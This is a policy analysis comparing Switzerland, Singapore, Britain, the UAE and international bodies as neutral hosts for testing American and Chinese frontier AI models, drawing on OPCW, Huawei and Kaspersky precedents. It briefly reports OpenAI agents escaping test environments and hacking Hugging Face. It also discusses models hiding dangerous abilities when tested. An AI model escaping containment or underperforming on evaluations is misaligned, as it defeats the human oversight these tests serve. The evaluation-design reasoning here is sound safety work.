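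The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. A year later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also led the New York talks of September 2026, agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs for 90 days.

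In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had also met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University, at two unpublicised meetings in Geneva in 2023 to discuss AI risks. So the city has suited both sides for official and private talks on AI. But they can also talk elsewhere, as Trump and Xi did in 2026 when they discussed AI in each other's countries.

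### The Geneva AI summit of 2027

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, continuing a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The theme will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of the two priorities is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, is leading the preparations for the government. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

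The published plans do not mention testing models. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Swiss ambassador Schneider described the task as bringing together the many existing forums on AI governance. That is useful diplomatic work, but a small, finished test on released models would probably interest the Americans more than another declaration.

China may have its own reservations about Switzerland. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He warned of arbitrary surveillance and said AI must be firmly anchored in human rights, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). China is not a member of the coalition and often takes such language as criticism. Switzerland would do better to keep these views out of a testing agreement.

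### Testers and computers

No Swiss team took part in the Network's joint exercises. Switzerland's closest equivalent to a national testing body is the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity in Zug, a non-profit that looks for security flaws in digital products. Its engineers could help inspect a sealed machine, but that is different work from measuring what a frontier model can do.

Most of the Swiss expertise is at the two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. ETH researchers helped create AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. The American institute now called CAISI built on it for tests it published in January 2025, so the American government, at least, already trusts a Swiss-made test enough to use it.

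ETH has also tested American and Chinese models by name. In 2024 it worked with a Bulgarian research institute and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI on COMPL-AI, a set of tests based on the EU's AI law. Reuters reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 out of 1 on avoiding discriminatory answers and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B scored 0.37. These models are now very old, and the tests had little to do with weapons or serious hacking. But the researchers did publish unflattering scores for companies from both countries, which Singapore's official testers have avoided doing.

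Switzerland's main computing asset is Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. ETH, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre used it to train Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters. They released the model in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The project gave them experience of running a model across thousands of chips, which testers of small models don't get. Apertus doesn't compete with the best American and Chinese models, so the Swiss have no rival model to protect.

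Alps has ample room for a test, since even 100 chips would be less than 1% of its chips. But the national weather service runs its forecasts on Alps, and secret weights would be safer on a small separate system, as they would in Singapore.

Chinese testers might have trouble getting into an ETH laboratory. In 2024 the university tightened its screening of applicants from China and several other countries, partly to comply with export controls. Switzerland would need a site outside the university, or an exception for named testers. It might also do best to provide the building and let people with more practice, perhaps from Singapore, run the tests.

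### Chip rules and tariffs

The United States has treated Switzerland inconsistently. The AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced, would have let 18 close allies buy advanced American chips almost freely, but would have put Switzerland in a middle group with Singapore and limited how many chips each could import. The chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for exports to Singapore but not to Switzerland. A Swiss laboratory could therefore buy its own chips more easily than a Singaporean one, though the limits on supplying computing power to Chinese companies apply in both countries.

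Switzerland is no less exposed to American pressure in other ways. In August 2025 Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest on any country. Three months later he agreed to lower it to 15%, after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. After this, the Swiss government might hesitate to publish a damaging result about an American model. It would also have to consider its free trade agreement with China, which has been in force since 2014.

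### How the Spiez Laboratory tests chemical samples

The best Swiss precedent for a contested test is in chemistry. The Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Swiss defence ministry, analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that enforces the global ban on these weapons. Governments that accuse each other of poisoning people have agreed to this procedure:

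1. The OPCW sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors. A state can reject anyone on the list without giving a reason, but once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove a member of the team. The inspectors choose what to inspect, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.
2. The inspectors bring their own approved equipment, which the inspected state may examine on arrival.
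3. They split each sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one for reference, the inspectors use two on the spot, and they set aside five for laboratories elsewhere, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*.
4. If the OPCW wants a further analysis, it sends sealed portions to at least two independent laboratories. It gives the samples new codes and adds a control, which contains a chemical known to the OPCW, and a blank, which contains none, as slides by Atas show. The laboratories can't tell which samples are real.
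5. The laboratories report to the OPCW, which does not reveal which of them it used.

A laboratory that misses the chemical in a control is not sensitive enough, and one that finds something in the blank has contaminated its samples or misread its instruments.

To qualify, a laboratory must also earn at least two A grades and a B in its last three regular tests. Each test involves six samples and allows 15 days, and a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. The United States, China and Russia have two each. Singapore has one, at DSO National Laboratories, and it earned the same grades as Spiez between 2023 and 2025.

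In this system Spiez is only an operator. It finds out what is in a sample, the OPCW puts the results together, and governments decide how to respond, so nobody has to trust Switzerland alone. An AI version could likewise have several qualified laboratories, including an American one and a Chinese one, all of which would have to pass the same practice tests on models with known flaws.

However, when the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, it insisted that no sample collected in the United States go to a foreign laboratory. If the United States would not send chemical samples abroad, it is unlikely to let the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra leave the country.

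### The Salisbury dispute of 2018

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for help. On 4 April Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the organisation's executive council voted it down. China was one of the few countries in favour. It may well expect a country under suspicion to take part in AI tests too.

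Four laboratories analysed the samples, according to OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018). The OPCW reported on 12 April that their results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but did not say who had used it.

Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had received confidential information from Spiez. According to VOA, he said the laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical weapon, and its precursor, and that NATO countries had stocked BZ but Russia had never developed it. Citing a Swiss laboratory presumably made his claim more persuasive than citing a Russian one would have.

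The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on 18 April that the BZ precursor came from the control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared the control, and it had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW team in Salisbury", according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. Two laboratories had found the precursor, so the hidden control, which Russia had presented as evidence of a cover-up, had worked as intended.

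Spiez could not defend itself against the accusation. Its spokesman, Andreas Bucher, said it could not "confirm or deny anything" because its contract with the OPCW bound it to confidentiality (The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*). The full public answer came four days after the accusation, a long time in a diplomatic crisis.

Lavrov's statement also raised the question of how Moscow knew what Spiez had reported. Britain's representative at the OPCW suggested that Russia might be hacking the laboratories. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's network, and later said the men had planned to travel on to Spiez. A small neutral laboratory had become an espionage target within weeks of receiving a sensitive sample, and one that held an unreleased AI model would be a more valuable target.

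An AI host would need hidden controls too, such as a model with a planted backdoor or a task with a known answer. It could prevent a dispute like Lavrov's by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of controls before the test and the list itself afterwards. Anyone could then check within minutes whether a surprising result came from a control. The agreement should also let the laboratory respond publicly if a government misquotes its findings.

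### Chemical samples and AI models

In some ways an AI model is easier to handle than a chemical sample, which decays. The intact chemical may disappear in weeks or last for years, although chemists can often identify it from its breakdown products, according to the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016). A host can keep an exact copy of a model's weights and check years later that nobody has changed it. If the developer disputes a result, a second laboratory can test an identical copy.

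But part of a soil sample reveals very little about a country's chemical industry, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights has the whole model. A host can freely send copies of an open-weight model to several laboratories. For a closed model, the equivalent of the reference portion would be an encrypted copy that nobody could open unless both the developer and the host agreed. Keeping such a copy would make a later double-blind retest possible.

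Another difference is that OPCW inspectors collect samples themselves, while an AI developer would choose which model to send. A retest would show whether the host had measured that model correctly, but not whether the developer had sent the right one.

Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability. Suppose each of two laboratories has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous substance. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But if a model hides the same ability from both laboratories, the chance that both miss it stays close to 10%. To get much benefit from a second laboratory, a host would have to give it a different method. For example, one team could test the model's behaviour while the other looked for hidden abilities by examining its activations or retraining it.

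Chemists also have a narrower question to answer, since they usually look for specific compounds. The OPCW's database holds records on more than 5,000 of them. Nobody has a similar list of everything a model might do. If a model breaks into a test network, the recorded commands are strong evidence that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### Kaspersky's move to Zurich

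Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, tried to use Switzerland's reputation to win back trust. In 2017 the US government had ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, fearing that Russia could spy through them. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and sends suspicious files to its maker for analysis.

In 2018 the company began moving this work to data centres in Zurich. It also opened a centre there where governments and customers could inspect its source code. By the end of 2020 its Swiss data centres were processing suspicious files from customers in Europe, North America and several Asian countries.

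In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the software anyway. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September. The department's main objection was that the company was still subject to Russian law, so the Russian government could order it to hand over data or send out a harmful update, wherever the servers were. Kaspersky said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, but the department concluded that no such measure would be enough.

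Zurich was a good place for Kaspersky to let inspectors check its source code, but the US government was worried that a later update could change that code. For the same reason, a good test result from Switzerland would probably not win a Chinese developer access to the American market.

The comparison with Kaspersky is less discouraging for testing, because Kaspersky was asking Americans to keep its software on their computers for years, while a host would only be asking Washington to believe a test result. American officials could use a finding that a Chinese model is dangerous without trusting its developer, but they would have much more trouble believing a finding that it is safe.

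### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which chose it because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company. They had it sell machines with weakened encryption to many customers so that American and German analysts could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020.

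The precedent a Chinese official would be most likely to raise is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that customers believed to be independent but that was secretly under American control. The case is more damaging because Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993 and had later benefited from it, as a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020.

*Operation RUBICON*, a legal assessment of the Crypto AG affair, finds it unlikely that Switzerland violated its duties under the law of neutrality, unless the company supplied or serviced rigged machines for Yugoslavia during or just before the Kosovo War of 1999, or for Iraq around the invasion of 2003. It adds that the affair supports Switzerland's image as a "Western neutral". A treaty duty to stay out of wars evidently does little to stop a neutral country from helping one side to spy in peacetime,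 which is when the AI tests would take place.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected it had Western ties. They were right, and Beijing will probably be at least as careful with its AI models. The customers who suffered had bought machines they could not fully inspect. A Swiss host should therefore expect China to demand to inspect the hardware and software for itself, and to know who owns every supplier. China would be as suspicious of a sealed machine with American chips in Zurich as in Singapore.

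The Swiss parliament's public inquiry into its own country's spies is at least a point in Switzerland's favour. The Swiss could build on it by passing a law that bars their intelligence service from entering the laboratory or using anything from it, and by letting the same parliamentary committee check that the service complies.

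## Would another country or an international body be a better host?

Another country or an international body probably wouldn't be a better host in the next few years. Britain has far better testers than Singapore or Switzerland, but it is one of America's closest allies, and China would expect it to take America's side. An international body could give China the equal say it wants, but none can test a model yet, and the Trump administration opposes creating one that could.

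### Countries that have shown an interest

No other government appears to have offered to test American and Chinese models on behalf of both. The closest thing to a list of interested countries comes from a statement that Norway and Finland launched at the United Nations in September 2026. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, who want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. By 21 September, the signatories included Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan, but not the United States, China, Britain, South Korea or Switzerland. Signing required little of these leaders, so it shows only that they are interested.

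Britain would be the obvious choice on skill alone. Its AI Security Institute has the staff and cyber ranges, and some early access to American models. But Britain shares intelligence with the United States, and its institute assessed China's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. China attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and signed its declaration, so it is willing to discuss AI safety in Britain, but that does not mean it would let British officials examine an unreleased Chinese model.

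Britain is also helping to build a testing group without China. On 9 November 2026 Britain, France, Japan and six other countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The developers also committed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate", which leaves them room to refuse. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did any Chinese company. If this group works well, American developers will have even less reason to accept a host that involves China. A neutral host could still copy the group's reporting format.

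A South Korean government institute has already run the same tests as Singapore's. But South Korea has a similar problem to Britain's, as a treaty ally of the United States that hosts about 28,500 American troops. China is also its largest trading partner and has punished it before, which a Korean tester would remember when about to publish a bad result for a Chinese model. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, Beijing restricted group tours there, and Chinese authorities closed many shops belonging to Lotte, the company that had provided the land.

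The UAE is not a treaty ally of the United States, and it has mediated prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. It has plenty of money and will soon have a lot of computing power. The Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. But the UAE got this American technology partly by moving away from China. G42 sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft put US$1.5 billion into it in 2024. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a bigger conflict of interest than Singapore's, which has a stake only in Anthropic. The UAE also develops its own models and has no well-known government institute for testing other developers' models. It lies across the Gulf from Iran, which the United States went to war with in 2026.

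Kazakhstan is a less obvious candidate, but it signed the September statement and joined China's new AI organisation, WAICO. It also has some experience as a host. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of nuclear fuel at a Kazakh plant for countries that can't buy fuel elsewhere. Kazakhstan guards the fuel but doesn't decide who gets it. Kazakhstan has no known frontier AI testers, so it could only offer a building. Switzerland can offer that too, and it has a longer record as a host and better engineers.

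### How Britain tested Huawei's equipment

Britain has the longest experience of testing a Chinese company's products with deep access. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. British phone companies were buying Huawei's network equipment, and the government wanted to know whether it was safe.

Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, a few dozen specialists with British security clearance. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the arrangement but set up an oversight board the following year, chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A Huawei executive was the deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the phone companies. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether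 the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The staff could read Huawei's source code, which the company showed to very few outsiders. The oversight board said in its 2019 report that the centre had told British phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in the previous year. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption software, some of them long out of date. The centre also struggled to show that the code it had inspected was the code running on British networks, because Huawei's process for building the software from its source code didn't give consistent results. A host has the same problem when it tries to show that the model a developer sells is the one the developer submitted for testing.

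The NCSC, part of GCHQ, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks, although the United States had lobbied for a complete ban.

Six months later the British government changed its mind. In May 2020 the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told phone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Many of the government's MPs had also been demanding a ban, so the chip restrictions may not have been the only reason.

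The centre's work was good and made British networks safer. But its tests of how well Huawei had built a product could not settle the question that mattered most to ministers, which was whether to depend on the company for another ten years. Kaspersky had much the same difficulty after its move to Zurich. A host for AI tests should therefore avoid suggesting to Chinese developers that a good result will open the American market to them.

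Chinese developers may see the Huawei case as a warning against being tested, because Huawei paid for ten years of testing, its critics quoted the results, and it lost the market anyway. This is another reason for a host to let developers fix problems before anyone else hears about them. Having Huawei fund the British testing made sense because it was the only company being tested and wanted to keep its customers. In an American–Chinese test, the two governments should pay the host equal shares, so that neither a developer nor one government alone pays the testers' salaries.

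### Singapore's proposals for a convention and an audit body

Singapore itself has suggested that an international body should do some of this work. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and creates institutions, but leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, compared the proposal to the UN's climate treaty.

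Balakrishnan didn't specify the convention's powers or members, though he wanted all states to have a meaningful stake, which suggests that any UN member could join. He also said the world may need an institution that does for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA do in their fields. The ITU mainly gets countries to agree on technical standards and doesn't inspect anyone, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

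An AI body modelled on the ITU could settle how to run and report a test, but somebody else would have to run it. One modelled on the IAEA could run the tests itself. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept the IAEA's inspections, whereas the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons, only let it inspect civilian sites that they volunteer. But the same exception would defeat the purpose of an AI body, because its inspectors could not demand access to the two countries with the most dangerous models.

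In their equally cautious September statement, Norway, Finland and others only ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Garekar described the statement as a call for binding international oversight, which goes further than the text.

At a bank's conference in Singapore on 12 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption the harder but more sustainable* (2026) describes a more modest proposal at the same event. In that account, Wong acknowledged that a binding global framework may be realistic only over time, and for now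 wanted frontier developers to have independent governing boards and mandatory audits.

The two accounts are consistent if Wong sees the watchdog as the long-term goal and audits as the first step. He does not appear to have said who would do the auditing in the meantime, who would belong to the watchdog, or whether it could require an unwilling company to provide a closed model. An audit may also cover less than it seems to, because an auditor can check a company's procedures and records without running a dangerous test on its model.

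Even with goodwill, a treaty would take years, and frontier models change every few months. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the first agreement under it with binding targets for cutting emissions took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified that agreement.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Neither government seems to have answered Singapore's proposals directly, but both had stated their general positions that same week. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took the same position at the Security Council the next day, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Singapore's choice of model won't have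 helped either, since Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention in January 2026.

China sounds much more open to a UN role than the United States does. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said on 24 November that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But Fu has not said that China would let UN staff test an unreleased Chinese model. In the same speech, he warned countries against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers. Beijing evidently wants a UN body partly to restrain American export controls. It also risks little by supporting such a body while Washington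 blocks it.

American companies are more open to the idea than their government is. At the Security Council meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check that others are keeping their commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Their support is useful because their companies own the closed models that a host would most like to test, but the companies could send one abroad only if the US government tolerated it.

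### WAICO and the UN scientific panel

China already has its own international AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai and set up to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The United States is not a member.

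WAICO is outside the UN system, even though Beijing believes the UN should be the main channel. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a plan Xi Jinping proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

So far WAICO seems to be mainly about development. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of poorer countries, and at the same conference he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. No laboratory, testing programme or way of settling disputes has been announced. WAICO could probably get testers faster than a new UN body could, because Shanghai AI Lab is in the same city and already has its own evaluations for extreme risks. But if WAICO relied on that lab, Washington would regard the result as a Chinese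 test, even with 28 other countries involved.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is better placed to be fair. Its 40 members include American and Chinese scientists and serve as individuals, and Yoshua Bengio is one of its co-chairs. But its job is to summarise research, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel has no laboratory and no right to see a company's models. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing its members.

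The panel can move quickly when the evidence is available. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in September, two months after AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on how it happened. It could similarly review a neutral host's methods and published scores after a test. Beijing would probably welcome a review by a UN panel, and Washington could ignore it without having to block anything.

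None of these bodies could therefore run a test today. The only international group with practical experience is the Network, which doesn't include China.

### The options compared

The table gives rough judgements. "Time to start" means the time needed for a basic test of models that anyone can download or buy access to. Tests of unreleased models would take longer everywhere except perhaps in Britain.

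| Host | Acceptable to Washington | Acceptable to Beijing | Existing testers | Access to models | Own stakes | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Possibly | Possibly | Small government institute | Released models | Shares in Anthropic; trade with China | 1–3 months |
| Switzerland | Yes, as a venue | Yes, as a venue | University researchers | Released models | Exports to both countries | 6–12 months |
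| Britain | Yes | Unlikely | Over 100 technical staff | Some American models before release | Alliance with the United States | Immediately |
| South Korea | Probably | Doubtful | Government institute | Released models | American troops; trade with China; its own models | 3–6 months |
| UAE | Possibly | Possibly | No known government institute | Released models | Shares in three American developers; its own models | A year or more |
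| New UN body | No, under Trump | Probably | None | Whatever a treaty allows | Rivalries among its members | 5 years or more |
| WAICO | No | Yes | None known | Released models; perhaps Chinese ones earlier | Chinese leadership | 1–2 years |

The hosts with the best testers and access are the least acceptable to Beijing, and the bodies Beijing prefers are unacceptable to Washington. Singapore isn't the best on any criterion, except perhaps speed among the countries both governments might accept, but it has no disqualifying weakness.

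Singapore also has less commercial interest in the result than South Korea or the UAE because it isn't trying to compete with the models it would test. Wong said in June that Singapore's advantage lay in testing, refining and scaling AI applications, not in building the largest frontier models, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026).

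### Two hosts running the same tests

Two countries, such as Singapore and Switzerland, could run the same tests on the same models. This would protect against mistakes, as using several laboratories does for chemical weapons inspectors. It would also make it harder for a great power to suppress a result by pressuring one small country.

How much protection a second host gives depends on who may publish. Suppose each host has a 20% chance of stopping under pressure (an invented figure), and that the two decide independently. If either host may publish alone, the chance of getting no result is 4%. If both must finish before anything is published, it is 36%, which is worse than using one host. The agreement should therefore let one host release its scores if the other drops out, with a warning that nobody has confirmed them.

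The two hosts' decisions wouldn't be independent in practice, because one American export order could cut off both Singapore and Zurich from a closed model at the same time. Two hosts would also double the number of places from which a spy could steal closed weights. The arrangement is much better suited to open-weight models, which both hosts can download beforehand and keep.

A cheaper version would split the work between the two countries. Singapore could run the tests, while Switzerland kept the fingerprints of the models and questions, repeated a random sample of the tests and heard complaints. Singapore would then not have to rule on complaints about its own work, and Switzerland would need only a small technical team. Britain could help by giving Singapore its older cyber ranges for practice, provided the Chinese could inspect them too.

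### One venue with testers from both sides

The other mixed design puts American and Chinese testers in the same neutral building, where each side tests the other's models. Argentina and Brazil have done something like this with nuclear sites since the early 1990s. Each had worried about the other's nuclear programme, so they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The IAEA inspects the sites as well. The precedent is encouraging, but Argentina and Brazil had begun to trust each other before they set up the agency, and the United States and China have not.

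Rivals do have one great advantage as testers, because they want to find dangerous capabilities in each other's models. American and Chinese teams would both try very hard to show what the other side's model can do, while a neutral tester may give up too early and report that a dangerous model is safe.

They would also be tempted to exaggerate. The host could deal with much of this by accepting only findings it can reproduce. If the Chinese team says that an American model broke into a practice network, the host's engineers can restore the network, run the model again with the same instructions and count how often it succeeds.

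The more serious drawback is that testers who spend two weeks learning how to get the best hacking out of a rival's model would go home knowing how to use it as a weapon. The two governments should therefore start with released models, which each side's experts can already study at home, and give visiting teams access to unreleased ones only after the host has shown that it can stop records from leaving the building.
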